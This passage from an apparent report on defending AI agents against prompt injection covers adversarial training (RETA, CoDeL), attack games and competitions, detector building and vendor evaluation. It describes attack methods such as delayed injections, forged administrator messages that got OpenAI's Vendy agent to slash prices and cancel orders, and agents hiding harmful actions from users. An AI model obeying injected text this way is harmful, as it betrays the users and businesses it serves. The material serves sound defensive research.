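2. A language model describes the strategy behind the injection.
3. A judge scores from 1 to 5 how well a dictionary of known strategies explains it.
4. The attacker earns a variety reward of 1 − (score − 1)/4, so a familiar strategy earns nothing and a completely new one earns 1.
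5. Every 50 training steps, the software updates the dictionary with new strategies that worked.

The defending model then trains on all the successful attacks. Before each tool call, it must point out any text in the latest tool result that is meant to redirect it, and explain why the call follows from the user's request. It earns separate rewards for avoiding the attacker's goal, completing the user's task and reasoning well.

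RETA's researchers tested what each part contributed, using the small model Qwen3-4B and an adaptive attack called Genetic Search, on 40 AgentDojo cases:

| Training | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| Fixed attacks only | 50.0% |
| Attacks found by the varied attacker | 17.5% |
| Full RETA, with reasoning and separate rewards | 7.5% |

With only 40 cases, small differences mean little, but the gap between fixed and varied attacks is large. RETA isn't the full contest that Mądry and colleagues described, because its attacker targets only the undefended model, so the defender never trains on attacks designed to beat its improved version.

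### CoDeL and delayed attacks

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) update the attacker's target after every round. They also noticed that most training attacks demand a harmful action immediately, so they rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent would first make several reasonable tool calls. The attacker's goal stayed the same, but the success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. Against TSGuard, which monitors an agent's steps, it rose from 8.3% to 54.2%.

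CoDeL's attacker chooses when the injection appears, which method it uses and what text it contains. It tries promising combinations more often while still exploring others, and gives higher scores to attacks that take longer to show their effect. After each round, the defender trains on the successful attacks and on ordinary tasks.

The defender loses 8 points if it carries out the attacker's goal and gains 2 for recognising and refusing it. It also gains 1.2 for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so abandoning the task is a poor way to stay safe.

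The table shows attack success rates without CoDeL, then with it:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 36.4% → 4.2% | 18.9% → 5.1% |
| InjecAgent | 22.1% → 1.0% | 29.9% → 2.0% |
| ASB | 37.7% → 4.3% | 37.7% → 0% |

The 88.5% reduction in the paper's abstract applies only to AgentDojo with Qwen. MELON and Meta SecAlign let through fewer attacks than CoDeL on AgentDojo with Llama, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with either defence.

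When Yang and colleagues replaced CoDeL's attacker with a fixed set of attacks, attacks on AgentDojo with Qwen succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 4.2% with the original attacker. Searching for new attacks helped, but most of the reduction in successful attacks came from the rest of the training.

### Were the test attacks independent of the training attacks?

RETA separates its training and test suites better. Its researchers trained it on AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and daily-life suites, then tested it on AgentDojo's four original suites with six adaptive attacks. The attacks' average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama-3.1-8B.

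Those averages come from 240 runs per model, with each of the six attacks tried on the same 40 cases. On Qwen, the 2.92% average represents seven successes, three of them by Genetic Search. An attacker who tried all six would therefore have beaten RETA in three to seven of the 40 cases, or 7.5% to 17.5%.

The attackers also seem to have been fairly weak. The researchers chose cases where a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model, but the adaptive attacks succeeded in only 32.1% of runs on undefended Qwen. They beat Meta SecAlign in 12.5% of runs, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against a larger model trained with that method. RETA's low figures don't show how it would do against an attacker that strong.

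CoDeL's main results are less independent because Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on different parts of the same benchmarks. The agent had therefore practised using the same applications it was tested on, which may explain why it completed more ordinary AgentDojo tasks after training (77.9%, compared with 63.2% before).

Yang and colleagues also tested CoDeL with two adaptive attack suites from other groups. Attacks succeeded in 8.1% of cases with AutoDojo and 12.4% with ASPI, two to three times the rate in the main test. These figures are better evidence than the main test's, although both suites use AgentDojo's applications. A third test set, LatentDojo, came from CoDeL's own attacker.

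The same study retrained RETA on its own data and measured attack success rates on AgentDojo of 11.9% with Qwen and 10.2% with Llama. These results come from a study of a competing method, but they suggest that RETA's original figures depend partly on the training data and the test cases. There are no published results for either method on models larger than 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much protection either would add to a frontier model.

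### From an attack in use to a fix

OpenAI also feeds attacks from the real world into its Atlas loop. It imitates the techniques that outside attackers use, then improves the model or the safeguards around it. A company that can't retrain its model can still follow most of this process. If a fraudulent invoice gets past the invoice assistant, the company could:

1. Save the invoice, the employee's request, every tool call, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools.
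2. Reproduce the attack in the test copy.
3. Turn it into a regression test, which runs after every change and checks whether the harmful payment happens.
4. Use the invoice as the starting point for an automated search, to find other versions that work.
5. Fix the weakness, then test the fix with versions that played no part in designing it.

The right fix depends on what went wrong:

| Finding | Most direct response |
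|---|---|
| The assistant paid an account that isn't on the supplier list | A rule in the payment function |
| Hidden text distorted a summary | New training cases, or a detector that removes hidden text |
| A message falsely claimed to come from a manager | A check of the sender's identity outside the model |
| A fraudulent change of bank details looked exactly like a genuine one | Confirmation by phone, using a number already on file |

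A training case needs a correct answer as well as an attack. For the distorted summary, the correct answer would be an accurate summary of the same document, not a refusal. The training data should also include documents with instructions the user wants followed, because some of RETA's failures came from a model that distrusted information it needed for the user's task.

The company should keep some types of attack out of training. If it trains on one version of an invoice and tests on a reworded copy, a pass may show only that the model has learned that trick. Google used different tools, conversations and private data in its training and test sets, but both sets used the same attack methods, which limited what its results could show.

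A company that runs its own small model could afford this kind of training. One CoDeL run took about 14 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, plus about $20 for the attacking model. Companies that rent a model can report any attacks they find to its maker and fix the parts of their application that they control.

### When to change the design instead

More training is a poor response to a weakness that ordinary code could remove. GPT-Red found such a weakness in Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent with forged information that made a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It got Vendy to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

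Training might make Vendy less likely to accept that particular forgery. Checking the sender's account would stop anyone without administrator rights from changing prices, however convincing their message. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested in July.

Changing the design also makes sense when the model recognises an attack and carries it out anyway. RETA reports some failed cases in which the model described the injected goal as untrusted and then called the tool that completed it. A rule on the tool call could have prevented those actions, but better recognition wouldn't have.

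The acceptable success rate also depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. A rate of 0.05% may be acceptable if the result is a misleading restaurant recommendation, but a company shouldn't rely on a defence with that rate to protect its bank account, because an attacker can keep trying.

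## Attack games, competitions and courses, and the products built on them

People still supply many of the attacks that developers use for training and testing. Since 2023, companies and universities have asked the public to attack language models for fun or prize money. They have collected millions of attempts, and developers use the results to build detectors and benchmarks.

### The main games

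In Gandalf, a game the security company Lakera put online in May 2023, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Later levels have stronger defences, such as a longer warning in the prompt or a second model that checks the conversation. Players must enter the password to move up, so Lakera learns which attacks worked without anyone labelling them. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) report more than a million players and 40 million prompts and guesses. In late 2024 they also ran a controlled trial that assigned each player a model and task at random.

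HackAPrompt was a 2023 competition with $37,500 in prizes. Entrants had to make a model that had been told to do something else, such as translate a sentence, print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues report in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) that entrants beat nine of the ten challenges within days. The organisers held office hours on the chat server of Learn Prompting, a website that teaches prompt writing and offers courses in red teaming.

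Players of Tensor Trust, a game from the University of California, Berkeley, defend as well as attack. Each player writes a prompt that should make a model say "access granted" only to someone with the right code, then tries to break into other players' accounts. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) turned the results into two benchmarks in *Tensor Trust*.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition more closely resembles the attacks that agents face. Entrants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. A winning email had to reach the assistant, get past its defences and make it send a message the user hadn't requested. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase met all three conditions.

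Gray Swan's competitions with the UK AI Security Institute cover agents with many kinds of tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that allowed both direct and indirect attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one for indirect attacks only. In most of its scenarios, a successful attack also had to make the agent hide the harmful action from the user in its final answer.

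Lakera also has an agent version of Gandalf, called Agent Breaker. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used it in *Breaking Agent Backbones* to collect attacks on ten simulated applications.

| Game | Participants | Attempts | What counted as success | What became of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | The model printed the phrase or key | Public dataset, and a list of attack types that Lakera used to sort Gandalf's prompts |
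| Tensor Trust, 2023–24 | 3,244 attackers | 415,644 on other players | The model replied only "access granted" | Two benchmarks and a study of the players |
| Gandalf trial, 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | The player got the password | Public dataset |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | 839 | 461,640 | The assistant sent the attacker's message, undetected | A blocklist, public training and test sets |
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | The agent broke a stated policy | A benchmark of 4,700 attacks, which Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.5 |
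| Agent Breaker, 2025 | 947 | 194,331 different attacks | A score above 75 out of 100 | A benchmark of 210 attacks |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | The agent did the harm and, usually, hid it | A benchmark of 2,679 attacks, and data for model makers and government institutes |

The rows count attempts differently, and the games differ in difficulty, so success rates from one can't be compared with those from another.

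### From a winning prompt to a detector or a benchmark

An email sent to LLMail-Inject becomes training data in several steps:

1. The platform stores the email with the target model, the defences in use and the result.
2. Ordinary code checks whether the assistant called the email tool. If it did, the text was certainly an attack. About 29,000 different prompts passed this test, including many that a detector caught.
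3. A language model labels other texts as attacks or not, and names the strategy. The organisers checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 198.
4. The organisers remove repeats, which leaves 208,095 different prompts.
5. They recommend the 29,000 confirmed attacks for training detectors. About 3,000 prompts that also got past the defences serve as a harder test.

The second step matters because most prompts people type into a game fail. In HackAPrompt's practice area, only 7.7% of 560,161 prompts succeeded. A developer who labels every prompt from a game as an attack will train the detector on many failed attempts.

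The detector's developer then adds harmless texts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts. These included some 10,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a similar number from Gandalf and a related password game called Mosscap, and 10,000 ordinary emails from the energy company Enron. He used the combined data to train classifiers on the internal activations of language models.

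Benchmark builders are more selective. Toyer and colleagues kept only attacks that players had tried on several accounts and that had beaten at least one. They paired these at random with good defences and kept a pair if the attack worked against at least two of three models. After a manual check, 775 pairs remained for one benchmark and 569 for the other. Bazinska and colleagues reran all 10,935 successful attacks on seven models and kept the seven best for each version of each application.

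The 210 attacks in the benchmark were withheld to limit misuse and to stop model makers from training on the test, and only weaker attacks were published. On a scale from 0 to 1, the public attacks scored 0.18 on average and the benchmark attacks scored 0.56. A company that tests its application with the free public set is therefore running a much easier test than the one used for the published rankings.

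Duplicate attacks are hard to remove completely. Gray Swan's late-2025 competition removed exact copies, but 63 of the remaining successful attacks were nearly identical. One person wrote all 63, and each presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls. The template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### What a defence can learn from a game

Game data is more varied than the fixed texts in older benchmarks. Many of the LLMail-Inject attacks read like ordinary office email. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the competition, Meta SecAlign let through 32%, compared with fewer than 5% on earlier benchmarks, and GPT-5 mini let through 47%. The attacks also worked against a simple coding agent using GPT-4o, succeeding 37% of the time, compared with 58% against the email assistant using the same model.

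Games record everything a player tries, so defenders can also use them to study persistence. Pfister and colleagues calculated that ending a session after three blocked attempts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all of Gandalf's separate defences. This limit suits a chatbot, where the attacker has to keep using the same session. It would protect the invoice assistant less, because a fraudster can send each email from a new address.

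Between the first and second phases, LLMail-Inject's organisers used their data to block the first phase's attacks and close paraphrases of them, and updated the other defences. In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. The organisers changed so much at once that they can't tell which change helped. The updated version of Microsoft's text classifier caught 67.8% of the first phase's confirmed attacks but only 48.7% of the second's, which suggests that the players had switched to attacks it didn't detect.

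The rules of a game also shape what people send. HackAPrompt gave shorter prompts a higher score, and the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. In Gandalf the target is always a password, and the player sees the chatbot's reply at once. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow task limits how far their results apply to other applications. Even LLMail-Inject had only one harmful action, sending an email.

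An attacker who wants money from the invoice assistant has no reason to be brief, because a complete, convincing invoice hides an attack better than a one-line trick. The attacker also sees much less than entrants in Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, who could read the whole conversation up to the attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Games therefore give entrants more information than many real attackers have, but less reason to disguise an attack as normal business.

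A detector may also learn to recognise the game instead of the attack. Fomin tested for this by leaving one dataset out of the training and testing on it. When training and test texts came from the same sources, the classifier rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. With sources it had never seen, this fell to 91.2%. The share of Mosscap attacks it caught fell from 99.5% to 79.4%, though the two samples weren't identical.

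The Enron result is more worrying for an accounts office, because the classifier flagged about 17% of Enron emails as attacks when it had none in its training data. Fomin also tested Prompt Guard 2, which caught every attempt to extract hidden information, the aim of the password games, but only 37.3% of indirect injections. A vendor could accurately quote the first figure, but extraction attacks hardly matter to the invoice assistant.

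### Does learning to attack make someone a better designer?

There is little evidence that training developers to attack AI applications helps them design safer ones. The idea is plausible, since a developer who has broken a chatbot in ten minutes is less likely to trust a warning in a prompt. But a place on a leaderboard or a certificate from a red-teaming course measures skill in attacking. To learn whether the training improves designs, researchers would have to give it to some developers and not others, then have outsiders attack what both groups build.

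The closest evidence comes from Tensor Trust, whose players could read every attack against their accounts. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 12,531 break-ins. The owner returned within a week after only 27% of them, but changed the defence in 78% of those cases. The success rate of similar attacks against that owner then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to their success rate against other players. This estimate is based on 203 break-ins where the comparison was possible.

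Many of the repairs were narrow. Defences improved by 47.4 points against the exact text of a successful attack, but by only 16.5 points against a looser group of similar texts. Even the exact text still worked 36% of the time after the owner changed the defence, down from 86%.

The players were protecting imaginary money, and almost all their repairs were changes to a prompt. They couldn't remove a tool or add a payment limit, the changes that would help the invoice assistant most. Everyone could also read the attacks, so no group of players had to repair their defences without seeing what had gone wrong.

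Teaching attacks also spreads them. In 45% of the cases where the owner returned, they used the same kind of attack on someone else within a week. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether security tools could describe the technique to the victim without showing the full text. Courses could also describe attacks without showing them in full, but a student who never sees a working attack may find the danger hard to believe.

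### When the same firm runs the game and sells the defence

Lakera also sells the detector Lakera Guard, and Gray Swan tests models for the companies that make them. Fomin, whose paper criticises how developers test detectors, works for Zenity, another security vendor.

This overlap makes sense because a firm that runs a game sees new tricks early, while a public dataset starts to go out of date as soon as it appears. Skilled attackers can also help find weaknesses in a defence. Prize money attracts them, and companies with something to sell are willing to pay it. Outsiders benefit too, since Lakera, Microsoft and Gray Swan have all published at least some of their data.

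Regular competitions also keep the tests current. Gray Swan held its indirect-injection competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a public bounty for attacks on complete agent products, which should resemble real use more closely than simulated scenarios do.

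The most obvious danger is that a vendor tests its detector on the kind of attack it trained on. Fomin's 99.5% for Mosscap shows the kind of result such a test gives, and a buyer could not see the problem from the figure alone.

Vendors also have an interest in alarming results. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* describes a contest the security vendor ran in March 2025, in which more than 800 players sent 329,937 prompts to a chatbot guarding a secret phrase. The first of three "rooms" relied on instructions in the prompt, the second added input and output filters, and the third added an injection detector. The average success rate per attempt fell from 7% in the first room to 0.2% in the second and 0.003% in the third. Pangea says each new kind of guardrail made attacks more than ten times harder.

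The level-by-level results are less clear. In the first room, success fell from 12% on the easiest level to 0.4% on the hardest, though the levels added no new kind of guardrail. Success was 0.6% on the first level with filters. The players who reached that level were better, so the filters may still have helped, but the contest can't show how much. Nobody beat the level that allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer, which lowered the second room's average. The contest included no indirect injections, and the comparison leaves out clean utility.

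Pangea is right that a warning in the prompt is a weak defence, and tests by researchers with nothing to sell have found the same. But the figures from its contest make customers' existing protection look weak and the protection they could add look strong. Buyers have reason to check these results carefully, because they help Pangea sell its products.

Sponsorship is another concern, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon helped to design the scenarios for Gray Swan's late-2025 competition, which tested their models. Staff from the first three also co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models, which helps developers fix weaknesses but could also help them do well on later tests made from similar attacks. Gray Swan limits the problem by writing new scenarios for each round, and it hid the models' names from entrants. Dziemian and colleagues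 also published results unfavourable to some of the companies involved, including that attacks succeeded much more often against Meta SecAlign than against the Claude and GPT models.

### Questions to ask before buying

A company considering a detector for its invoice assistant could put these questions to the vendor:

1. Who attacked the product, and who paid them? The vendor's own staff, players of its game and an outside team have different skills and different reasons to report a failure.
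2. What did the attackers know, and what could they spend? Ask whether they had a description of the defence, could see its scores or could practise on a copy.
3. How many attempts did they make at each goal? In LLMail-Inject's first phase, teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 attempts to get past the text classifier and 506 to get past a language model acting as judge. A test that stopped after 20 could have made both look secure.
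4. Did any of the test attacks come from a source the vendor had never used for training? For an application that reads email, the test should consist mainly of indirect injections.
5. How many harmless documents did the product flag at the same setting? In Fomin's tests, one of Deepset's detectors caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Protect AI's flagged only 4.2% of harmless texts, but it caught just 8% of indirect injections.
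6. Can we try it on our own documents? *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that changes of format, such as wrapping text to look like a tool's output, can cause more false alarms on harmless content. Running last month's invoices through the detector would reveal this before any supplier goes unpaid.
7. May outsiders test the product and publish what they find, including the failures? If the contract forbids it, the buyer has only the vendor's word for the other answers.
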